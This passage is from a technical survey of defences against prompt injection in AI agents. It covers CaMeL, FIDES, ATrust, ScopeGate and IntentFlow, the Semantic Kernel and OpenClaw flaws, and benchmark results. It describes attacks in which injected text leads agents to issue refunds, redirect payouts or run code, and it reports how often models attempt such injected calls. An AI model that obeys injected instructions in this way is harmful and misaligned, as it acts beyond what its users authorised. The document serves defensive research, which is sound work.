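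The software also has to carry the labels correctly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's released code dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted values, so its policies let those values through. The fault is in that implementation, not the design, but a company that installed the code would have had less protection than the design is meant to provide.

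Someone also has to write the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues name as a limitation. They also warn that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to approve everything. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible remedy for prompt injection that doesn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies.

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, as the program reaches each call. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before it starts. In their example, a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when the program reaches the disconnect call, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT maps the paths the program could take, finds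 one that breaks the rule and sends it back to the privileged model for repair. Because it simplifies loops, it also rejects some safe programs.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Testers run each task normally, then again with attackers' instructions in the data that the agent's tools return.

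The newest results come from two teams that tested CaMeL against their own designs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough for a single computer. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) ran it on five models, including GPT-4o and the more capable Kimi-K2.5.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
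| Xu and colleagues, 15 models | None | 2,322 of 13,935 (16.7%) | 59.4% |
| | CaMeL | 20 of 13,935 (0.14%) | 24.9% |
| Zhang and Lu, GPT-4o | None | 46.7% | 70.9% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 33.9% |
| Zhang and Lu, Kimi-K2.5 | None | 8.3% | 90.1% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 43.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks were against one small model. But it completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent.

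One reason is that small models write poor programs. On 8 of Xu and colleagues' 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten rounds of repair, and on one model 68% did. The repairs also increased CaMeL's token use, to about 94,000 per run compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. Larger models sometimes did better. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased.

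These failures stop tasks from being completed but don't compromise security, because a program that doesn't run can't issue a refund. In three other defences that Xu and colleagues tested, the model writes rules about what to allow, so a mistake can let an attack through. These defences admitted between 214 and 676 attacks in the same test.

Bad code can't be the whole explanation. Kimi-K2.5 is good enough to complete 90% of the tasks without a defence, but it failed more than half of them under CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026), which measured a similar loss with GPT-4o-mini, attributes it to CaMeL's rigid execution paths. A program written before the agent has seen any data can't easily adjust when the data differs from what the program was written to handle.

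The size of the loss is disputed. *SecureClaw* (2026) also gives a low figure for CaMeL, 29 of 97 tasks, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest. All the low figures come from teams that have a competing design and had to connect CaMeL's code to models or test software it wasn't written for. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better programs. The finding that almost no attacks succeed is firmer, since it holds in all of these tests and follows from how CaMeL works.

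### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL fixes the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. FIDES relies on information-flow control, an older technique that labels data, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before anything leaves or changes the system.

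Each label in FIDES has an integrity part, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who could read both pieces may read the result.

Suppose a summary draws on a trusted internal note, which Ben, Chloe and Dev may read, and an untrusted customer message, which Ana, Ben and Chloe may read. Its label is then:

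- Integrity: trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- Readers: {Ben, Chloe, Dev} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chloe} = {Ben, Chloe}

The symbol ∩ means "the members of both sets". Ana may read the customer's message but not this summary, because the summary could reveal something from the note.

A policy is a condition on these labels. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones, which would read like this for the refund agent:

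- **Consequential actions:** issue a refund only if the decision to call the tool, the order number and the amount are all trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** send a text only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

Developers can relax a rule for individual arguments. A rule for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text, so that the agent can forward a summary of a web page.

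Labels are hard to use in an agent that plans as it goes, because a model's output can depend on anything in its context window. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. With this rule alone, one customer message would make every later call count as untrusted, and the agent could make no more refunds. To avoid this, FIDES puts data that would worsen the label in a variable, as Willison's controller does, and shows the model only the variable's name. Data that wouldn't change the label stays visible, so the model can still plan with it.

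When the planning model needs information from hidden data, FIDES can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. The label then also records the answer's type. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email remains untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, so a policy can allow it where it would reject free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policies. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policies in force, but the team examined them and judged that none was real.

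The cost in completed tasks varied by setting:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data let the agent do much of the work that the policies would otherwise have blocked. The exception was travel, where the policies already allowed most tools and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Better planners can therefore complete some of the tasks that weaker ones fail, which is a reason to expect the same with CaMeL.

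The test was easier for FIDES than use in a real company would be. The team marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every route the attackers took. A company has to decide which fields to distrust before it knows where attacks will come from. FIDES also controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about the data.

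### When Ana says "deal with this message"

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether a single sequence of tool calls works for any data. Summarising a message is data-independent, because the steps are the same whatever the customer wrote. "Deal with this message" is data-dependent, because a complaint about a cracked jug may call for a refund, while a question about delivery may call for a reply. The agent can't know which it has until some model reads the message.

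The planning model can prepare for both. Its program could have the quarantined model choose between "refund" and "reply", then run the matching branch. The customer can't add a third branch but can influence the choice, and asking for €150 will probably lead to "refund". If the program also takes the amount from the message, it calls the refund service with €150. The summary plan had no refund call, but this plan includes one because Ana's request was broad enough to justify it.

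A FIDES rule that accepts only trusted amounts would block this refund, but it would also block an honest customer's €40 refund. Instead, the developer could have the program look up the item's price in the order record, so that the message determines whether the company pays but not how much. The agent could also ask Ana to confirm, which works as long as she reads what she approves. Checks on argument values can narrow the choice further. But the customer's message can still affect whether the company pays, which it couldn't do under the summary plan.

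Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data-dependent, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

Vague requests are riskier under other defences too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to work out what to do from the content. They add that people typically don't spell out every detail when they use an agent.

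### Letting outside information in step by step

The main objection to strict separation is that a design that never lets outside text affect the agent's plan blocks helpful changes along with harmful ones. People use agents so that they don't have to specify everything in advance, and the missing details are often in text that someone else wrote. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. The outside text has changed what the agent does, and the user is better off. A tool's documentation also affects what an agent does, since the agent has to follow it to use the tool.

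The *AgentDyn* benchmark (2026) tests this kind of work with 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, daily life and software development. Its web pages and files often contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. In Zhang and Lu's tests, CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any of five models, while undefended agents completed between 18% and 72%. A score of zero on every model suggests that CaMeL can't express such tasks, though a poor fit between its code and the benchmark could have the same effect.

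Zhang and Lu designed ATrust in response. At the start, ATrust trusts only the user's request. A small language model splits each tool result into segments and marks each segment as related or unrelated to the task, given the information ATrust already trusts. ATrust condenses the related segments and adds them to the trusted information, which the agent uses to choose its next tool call. It drops the rest, including harmless advertisements. The small model therefore only has to judge relevance to the task and doesn't have to recognise attacks.

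In one case, a user asks the agent to send Alice the money in an account but keep enough for the electricity bill. The account holds 1,810 and the bill is 156.90, so Alice should get 1,653.10. The bill is on a page of the electricity company's website that also contains an attacker's instruction. A filter that removes suspicious pages stopped the attack but also removed the billing form. The agent then guessed that the bill was 100 and sent Alice 1,710, which left too little to pay the actual bill. ATrust dropped the attacker's instruction and kept the form, and Alice received the right amount.

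With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4%. The agent completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. The gain is six tasks out of 60, so it may be due to chance, but ATrust clearly avoids the collapse in task completion seen with CaMeL. On AgentDojo, with the same model and defence, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time and the agent completed 79.1% of tasks.

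In return, ATrust gives up the guarantee, because it depends on a model's judgement of every segment, whereas CaMeL's interpreter never has to judge whether a sentence is relevant. If the model wrongly admits a stranger's instruction, the agent trusts it. The mistake can also lead to others, because ATrust uses what it has admitted to judge later results.

Zhang and Lu measured this using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn. Without a defence, the standard attacks succeeded 50.2% of the time. ATrust reduced this to 3.6%. An automated search for more effective wording raised the rate to 8.3%, and a hand-written attack on the admission step raised it to 12.1%. ATrust still prevents most attacks, but a determined attacker can more than triple their success rate, and Zhang and Lu tried only two ways of defeating it.

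The protection also depends heavily on special training. When Zhang and Lu replaced their small model with general-purpose models without this training, attacks succeeded 23.7% and 35.1% of the time. They trained their own model on only 1,030 examples, which they admit can't cover the range of real tasks.

Another of their tests used the same trained model but had it judge every result against the user's request alone, without adding relevant segments to the trusted information. The agent completed 42.6% of tasks under attack, not much below the full system's 46.2%, but attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time instead of 3.6%. This complicates the case for step-by-step trust, because most of the recovered work seems to come from keeping relevant segments at all. Adding them to the trusted information mainly helps the model recognise what doesn't belong.

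Text can also be relevant without having authority. When Ana asks for a summary, the customer's wish for a €150 refund is relevant, because a good summary would mention it. ATrust would probably admit it, and the model that chooses the next call would then read it. Whether that model issued the refund would depend on its training to rank its sources. CaMeL's program for the same request has no refund call, so the message can't cause a refund, however the model interprets it.

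One product can use both approaches. Fixed plans suit requests that name the action, such as requests for a summary or report. Open requests need a more flexible approach, but an agent that handles them with ATrust still needs a check outside the model that can refuse a payment.

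## Making model output safe to pass to a tool

Any value in a tool call may have come from a stranger's text, so a tool has to be safe to run with whatever the model writes.

### From generated text to a running function

Suppose the refund agent's model has obeyed the customer's added sentence. It writes something like this:

```
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order": "1182", "amount": 900}}
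```

The agent's software turns this text into an action in four steps:

1. A parser recognises the text as a tool call and extracts the function's name and the two values.
2. A schema check compares the values with the tool's schema, which lists the inputs the tool takes and their types. Here the order must be a string of digits and the amount a positive number.
3. A dispatcher finds the function with that name.
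4. The function runs with the order "1182" and the amount 900.

The function receives a string and a number, without the labels that CaMeL or FIDES would have attached to show where they came from.

The schema check is still useful because it catches a missing amount, or a word where a number should be, before the function runs. Some model providers can guarantee that a call fits its schema by blocking any token that would break the format, but this guarantee covers only the form of the call.

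Similarly, the parser recognises a tool call by its format, so it can't distinguish a call the model chose to make from one it copied. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes a demonstration of this on six agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Researchers got a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call, and the framework ran it.

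### Why a valid type says nothing about safety

Whether a value is dangerous depends on what the function does with it, so checking its type is not enough. A file path, a web address and a database query are all strings, as Divya points out, but each needs a different check. A path might lead outside the folder the tool should use, and a web address might lead to a server inside the company.

The same researchers built ToFu, a program that calls tools with many well-formed but hostile values. A language model reads each tool's description and selects suitable tests, and ordinary code determines whether the tool has failed. For example, a tool described as reading files only in one folder fails if it reads a file elsewhere, even if nothing crashes.

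The team ran ToFu on 3,405 tools from 273 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. ToFu found 253 flaws, which affected 343 tools (about one in ten) on 118 of the servers. The study shows that these tools break their own stated limits, but it didn't confirm that an attacker could exploit each flaw in a real product.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 53 known flaws in MCP servers. Forty took effect when a model called a tool, and 13 when a tool was first registered with the agent. In 27 cases, an attacker could insert operating system commands. The average repair changed 204 lines of code in three files, so designing a tool safely takes less work than fixing it later.

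### A search value that became code

In May 2026 Microsoft published an account of two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Both already had fixes, and both are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.

CVE-2026-26030 was in the Python version of the framework. The researchers demonstrated it by building an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool first selects the hotels in that city, then compares them with the request.

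To make the selection, the tool pasted the city's name into the text of a short Python function and had Python evaluate the result as code. This design was a mistake because the developers meant the city to be data, but a specially written value could become part of the program. The schema check didn't stop such a value, since it was still a string.

The developers had foreseen the risk. Before evaluating the text, the tool checked its overall structure and searched it for banned names, and it also withheld Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past all these protections with a single prompt, which made the agent start a program on the computer it was running on. Python offers many ways to reach the same operation, and a list of banned names has to cover every one.

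An attack was possible only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used the search tool with the framework's in-memory data store and default filter. The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. A US government assessment added the day after publication listed no known exploitation.

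Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw, mainly by replacing a list of banned names with a list of permitted ones. The filter may now contain only simple elements, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and may call only functions on a safe list. The only standalone name it may use is that of the record it is filtering. The package also still blocks a list of attributes.

These checks make the filter much harder to abuse, but they have to be right because the filter is still code. A tool that only needs to search by city can avoid the problem entirely:

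```
matches = [hotel for hotel in hotels if hotel.city == city]
```

Here Python compares the model's value with each hotel's city and never interprets it as code. A strange value simply matches no hotels.

### A helper function that the model could call

CVE-2026-25592 involved Semantic Kernel's SessionsPythonPlugin, which lets an agent run Python in a sandbox, a closed-off environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own files. Helper functions copy files between the sandbox and the host, the computer that runs the agent.

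Only the application's own code should have called the download helper, but in the framework's .NET version, a developer had accidentally given it a tag that adds a function to the model's list of tools. The model could then use the helper to copy a file from the sandbox to a location it chose on the host, and the helper didn't check that location. In Microsoft's demonstration, this led to full control of the host without the sandboxed code having to break out.

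An agent was at risk if it used this plugin in a .NET version older than 1.71.0 and an attacker could influence the agent's input. Version 1.71.0 removes the tag, so the model can no longer call the helper, and checks file locations when a developer's own code calls the helper. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592*, the new version also turns off file uploads by default and lets developers list the folders for uploads and downloads. For teams that couldn't upgrade immediately, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, suggests a filter that checks each file path against a permitted list before the call runs.

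The records differ on which packages to upgrade. NVD lists Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core and Python versions before 1.39.3. The Python listing probably reflects a related flaw that Microsoft describes. In both the .NET and Python versions of the framework, the upload helper accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could have copied private files into the sandbox. Python users need 1.39.4 in any case to fix the search flaw.

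An attacker may have exploited a flaw before the team upgraded. For the search flaw, Microsoft advises teams to work out when they ran a vulnerable version, then search the host's records from that period for unexpected programs or connections started by the agent.

### Five checks from an audit of OpenClaw

The two flaws belong to a wider pattern, which *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* studied in the code of one system, OpenClaw. This is a personal agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use their files, command line, browser and stored passwords. The researchers collected the 602 security advisories published for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered usable faulty code for 446 of them.

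The team sorted flaws into five categories, each with a check that the code should have made. It then wrote search rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code.

| Category | Check | Semgrep rules | CodeQL rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe to pass to the code that executes it? | 5 | 3 |
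| Permission and isolation | Does this action stay within its sandbox, folder and size limit? | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | Is this web address, log line or error message safe to send? | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | May this caller use this function? | 9 | 4 |

By this scheme, Semantic Kernel's search flaw is a failure of the second check and its download flaw a failure of the third.

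The table counts rules, while the paper counts flaws by standard types of weakness. The largest group was 77 advisories in which someone could bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 involved file paths that led outside the permitted folder, and 30 involved inserted commands. Reviewers rated 12 of the 446 advisories critical and 134 high.

The scanners' standard rules missed most of these flaws. On 217 advisories published after the team finished writing its own rules, Semgrep's standard rules detected 21.7% and CodeQL's detected 13.8%. Adding the team's rules raised detection to 66.8% and 75.1%, respectively. These rates are generous because the team counted a flaw as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the later repair changed.

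On a current copy of OpenClaw, each scanner flagged more than 3,400 places in the code. A reviewer examined 50 of them, and six matched the weakness the rule described. The rules can help an auditor decide which code to read first, but they raise too many false alarms to be used to block releases automatically.

### Listing what the model can influence

A tool's author can start by listing every parameter the model can influence. Microsoft advises treating all of them as if an attacker had written them. For the refund tool, the parameters are the order number and the amount. If the tool also names a receipt file after the order, the file name belongs on the list. Ana's user name doesn't, as long as the software takes it from her login session and the model can't replace it. Letting the software fill in more values shortens the list.

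A list of what the model can write may miss data that reaches a tool without passing through the model. Microsoft found an example in a development version of AutoGen Studio, a program for prototyping agents. A service on the developer's computer accepted connections only from that computer and would start any program named in the request. When an agent running there opened a hostile web page, code in the page could connect to the service. The program's name came from the page, so the list wouldn't have included it. The maintainers fixed the problem before it reached a packaged release.

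Saved data is also easy to overlook. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports a flaw in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a separate product from Semantic Kernel. One user could hide code in a saved session's data, and the code would run when another user returned to an earlier point in the session.

### Keeping values out of code

The next step is to remove every place where a value on the list becomes part of a program. As in the hotel example, the author writes the code in advance and the model supplies only the data. If a tool has to start another program, it can pass each value as a separate argument instead of building one command line for the operating system's shell to interpret.

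This rules out the search flaw, but a coding agent can't use it because its job is to run code that the model has written. The data can also still do harm. Even if a tool runs no code from the model, it can delete the wrong file if the model gives it the wrong name.

### Permitted forms instead of banned ones

A tool's author can restrict a value by defining what the tool accepts or what it rejects. For example, the tool might accept only order numbers of exactly four digits. Defining what is accepted is safer when the author forgets something, because the tool rejects a legitimate value and someone complains. If the author forgets an entry on a list of banned values, the harmful value gets through and perhaps nobody notices.

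Lists of banned commands often fail to protect coding agents. The security company Adversa AI examined 11 open-source agents that run commands and got past the command filters in ten, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). The filters checked the text of a command, but the shell rewrites that text before running it, so the command that ran could differ from the one the filter checked. Only Continue, which evaluates commands in several stages, blocked every bypass in the test.

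Incomplete banned lists are also hard to find by reading code, because a reader has to know what should be on the list to notice that an entry is missing. They caused 16 of the OpenClaw advisories. Even with the audit's own rules, Semgrep detected only 37.5% of those 16, and CodeQL detected 50%.

A list of permitted values can still be too broad. A program that normally searches for files may also have an option that deletes them, so the list has to restrict the options as well as the program's name. A list also can't identify a permitted value that is wrong for the task. For example, a rule that allows any four-digit order number would accept the order number of a customer who never complained.

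### Confining file paths

A file path needs its own check because different paths can lead to the same file. A path can step up to the parent folder or pass through a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a system for finding flaws in MCP servers, recommends resolving the path to its full, final form and then checking that the result lies within a permitted folder.

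Suppose the refund agent may save receipts only in /srv/receipts. The tool resolves the path the model supplies, compares it with that folder and refuses any path outside it. The tool has to compare whole folder names, because /srv/receipts-old begins with the same characters but is a different folder.

The check can become outdated if another program changes a link after the tool resolves the path but before it opens the file. Ten of the OpenClaw advisories involved this kind of gap between a check and an action. Confinement also doesn't protect the files inside the folder, so the agent could still overwrite last month's receipts.

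### Exposing fewer functions

Removing one tag made Semantic Kernel's download helper unavailable to the model. To catch functions exposed by mistake, a tool's author can keep a list of the functions meant for the model and, after each release, compare it with what the framework actually offers. In the .NET case, this comparison would have revealed the helper before anyone attacked it. Splitting a broad function also helps. An agent that only needs to look up orders should get a function for that purpose, not one that accepts any database query.

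A function hidden from the model may still be accessible to others. Callahan describes a development assistant built into Google's Agent Development Kit that could run code. It was missing from the application's public listing, but it answered web requests without requiring a login, and one of the kit's commands published it to the cloud along with the agent. An attacker who can influence the model can also still use the functions the agent needs, such as the refund agent's refund function.

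### Running the tool in isolation

Isolation limits the damage when the other steps fail. In OpenClaw, every component runs with the full rights of the person who started the agent, so a mistake in one can expose everything that person can reach. Microsoft advises running AutoGen Studio in a container or under a separate account with few rights, and keeping the agent's browsing apart from the developer's identity. Services on the same machine should require a login, because an agent that reads web pages can bring a stranger's code onto that machine.

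A useful sandbox needs some openings, such as the download helper, and each one requires its own checks. If the refund tool runs in a container, it still needs a connection to the refund service and a login. The container can protect the company's other computers from the tool, but it can't stop the tool from sending €900 through that connection.

### Whose fault the flaws were

Microsoft attributes both Semantic Kernel flaws to how the framework and its tools trusted the model's output. It concludes that "the AI model itself isn't the issue", since the model turned language into tool calls as designed. The fixes support this view because they changed only the framework and closed both attack routes for every model.

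The judgement fits some attacks better than others. A model that passes a user's strange city name to the search tool is working as intended. If the value comes from a hidden instruction on a web page, the model has failed at something its maker probably trained it to do, but that one failure still shouldn't be enough to give a stranger control of a computer. Microsoft's own advice is to watch for manipulation of the model as well as for suspicious programs on the host.

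Older types of software flaw follow the same pattern. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing attackers to run code in 11 frameworks. Callahan reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found 11 flaws in six frameworks, mostly of types known for decades. Check Point argues that these types of flaw do more harm in agent frameworks because agents have broad access.

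Blaming a tool's design doesn't settle who has to fix it. Google at first refused to classify the exposed development assistant as a bug, according to Callahan, and later issued a partial fix. Nuka AI (2026), a personal research site, makes the unconfirmed claim that Microsoft's fix for the download flaw is incomplete and that Microsoft dismissed its reports as developer error. A company that uses a framework can't assume its maker will accept responsibility or a scanner will warn it. Neither the Google flaw nor the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework received a CVE number, so a scanner that relies on those numbers would miss both.

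In the Semantic Kernel cases, the tools did things their developers never intended. The €900 refund is harder to prevent because the refund function works as intended, with a real order number and a valid amount. To stop it, some component has to decide whether to allow this particular refund.

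## Authorising each tool call by its values

A policy enforcement point makes this decision. It is code outside the model that checks every tool call and can refuse it. In many agents, it checks only the tool's name.

### Which tools, and which calls

Capability gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent can call. The refund agent has no tool for deleting customer accounts, so no injection can make it delete one. Per-call authorisation means deciding whether each tool call may run, based on its actual values. It can allow a €40 refund and refuse a €900 one, although both use the same tool.

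Restricting which tools an agent can call can't prevent misuse of the tools it needs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that if software checks only a tool's name and schema, it treats the model's request for an action as permission to perform it. The software is then a confused deputy, using its own authority on behalf of whoever influenced the model.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for a product that checks agents' tool calls, gives a short rule that allows a call to a refund tool only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The stated requirement was $500 or less, so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500, which shows that even simple rules need testing at their limits.

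### An audit of three frameworks

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, audited the public code of three sets of tools for building agents to see whether anything checks the actual values in a model's tool call against a policy before the call takes effect. To count, the check had to be on by default and written in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. It also had to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call if something goes wrong.

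Because such code changes often, the audit names the exact versions.

| Framework | Version audited | Restricted by default | Not authorised by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | Which tools exist, and usually the form of their inputs | The values in a call |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | Which tools exist | The values in a call |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | Which actions exist, and what the Stripe key may do | Amount, customer, payment reference and similar values |

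All three had capability gating, but none had per-call authorisation by default. LangChain lets developers attach functions that observe a call, but returning a value from these functions doesn't reliably block it. Developers can also add a step in which a person approves calls. In LlamaIndex, each tool's author has to write this step.

The finding is about defaults in public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, reports no CVE, and did not see what checks Stripe's remote servers may run. An application is exposed only if its developer gives the agent tools that change something and adds no check. Ready-made checks existed before the audit. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one in March, a service that compares each request with a company's policies outside the agent's code. A developer still has to know that the framework does not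 do this checking itself.

### How often models attempt an unauthorised call

A missing check matters more if models often write calls they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion test of 27 models, in which an attacker's text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

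These rates measure attempts: a trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model wrote the unauthorised call or produced a planted piece of evidence, and the test software kept every call inside a sandbox. In a real system, an attempt becomes a breach only if the software runs the call. The same model could therefore have an attempt rate of 60% and a breach rate of zero behind a good check, but nearly equal rates under a framework's default settings.

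Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-air attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and both groups contained models with high rates. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups. It selected models for the cheaper group by price and suitability for heavy traffic, without data on which models companies run.

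The wording of the attack also made a large difference. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the injection asked for it crudely, and in 45.9% when it made the action look like part of the task. One person wrote all the attacks, and each used a single exchange, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

### ScopeGate's checks in order

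Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It receives the tool's name, the values in the call and some trusted context, and returns "allow" or "deny" without consulting a model. It works through five stages and stops at the first refusal:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. A misspelled or newly discovered tool fails here.
2. Permitted values: each argument with a list of permitted values must match an entry on that list.
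3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's ceiling.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the trusted context must include an idempotency key. This is an identifier for one intended operation, which lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only a call that has passed every earlier stage. Any error in the checks also leads to a refusal.

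ScopeGate's own tests found a flaw in the third stage of an early prototype. Computers use a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so a check that refuses an amount when "amount > ceiling" is true lets NaN through. The repaired check allows an amount only when "0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling" is true, which it never is for NaN.

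In the main demonstration, a fixed model output contained a tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code made the change on a simulated service. With ScopeGate in front of the tool, the same call failed at the second stage because the account wasn't on the list.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attacks, which included altered spellings, wrong data types and strange amounts. Another model then attacked it for 40 rounds, using the reasons for earlier refusals. ScopeGate refused all 29 attempts that were valid but unauthorised calls. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

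These results are unsurprising, since software can easily compare an account number with a short list. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. ScopeGate's developer also wrote the tests, and zero failures in 29 attempts doesn't rule out a true failure rate of several per cent.

### A refund to an unknown account

Suppose the refund tool also takes the account to pay. A message about order 1182 explains that the customer has changed banks and wants €150 sent to a new account, ACCT-7730. The company has only ACCT-2051 on file. Ana asks the agent to refund €150 to the account named in the message, and the model writes exactly the call she asked for:

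```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "1182", "amount": 150, "account": "ACCT-7730"}}
```

Ana started the agent from the page for order 1182. Before the model read anything, the software took the order number from that page and the account from the company's payment records, and put both into the policy:

```
issue_refund:
  order must be one of:    "1182"
  account must be one of:  "ACCT-2051"
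  amount:                  from 0 to 200
  idempotency key:         required
```

ScopeGate would handle the call like this:

| Stage | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists issue_refund | Pass |
| Permitted values: order | 1182 is on the list | Pass |
| Permitted values: account | ACCT-7730 is not on the list | Refuse |
| Money ceiling | €150 is below €200 | Not reached |
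| Idempotency | The software has attached a key | Not reached |

Only the rule about the account stops this refund. The rule is sensible because someone who has broken into a customer's email can also claim to have changed banks. But the model made no mistake, and the refusal goes against what Ana asked for. Whether her request should count as permission depends on who is entitled to write the policy.

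### Should a model help write the policy?

Mellafe Zuvic bars any part of the policy from coming directly or indirectly from a model's output, even rules drafted before the agent is in use. The stated reason is that a model-written policy would be circular, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule for judging it. The ban would seem to exclude AWS's option of writing a rule in ordinary language and having software convert it, if a language model does the converting.

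A fixed list records only what the company permits in general, not what the user wants now. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent instead picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address comes from a trusted source and would pass a check against a list of company addresses, but the user never chose it.

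IntentFlow, a system released in November 2026, has a model read the user's request and draft an "intent contract" listing the action and the people, files or addresses that the user authorised. Ordinary code uses a directory to resolve phrases such as "my manager". IntentFlow then checks each argument that determines whom or what a call reaches. The argument's value must match the contract or appear in the request, and it must come from a permitted source. The source check resembles the label checks in CaMeL and FIDES.

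The main comparison is with a system that checks only where values came from:

| Test | Source check only | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ran, main test | 101 of 200 (50.5%) | 24 of 200 (12.0%) |
| Attacks that ran, using a trusted but wrong value | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Harmless tasks completed, main test | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Harder harmless tasks completed | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

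All 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow changed content, such as an email's subject or a file's text. None of the 134 attacks on a recipient, path or similar value succeeded. As with a fixed plan, an attacker can still change an email's content but not its recipient.

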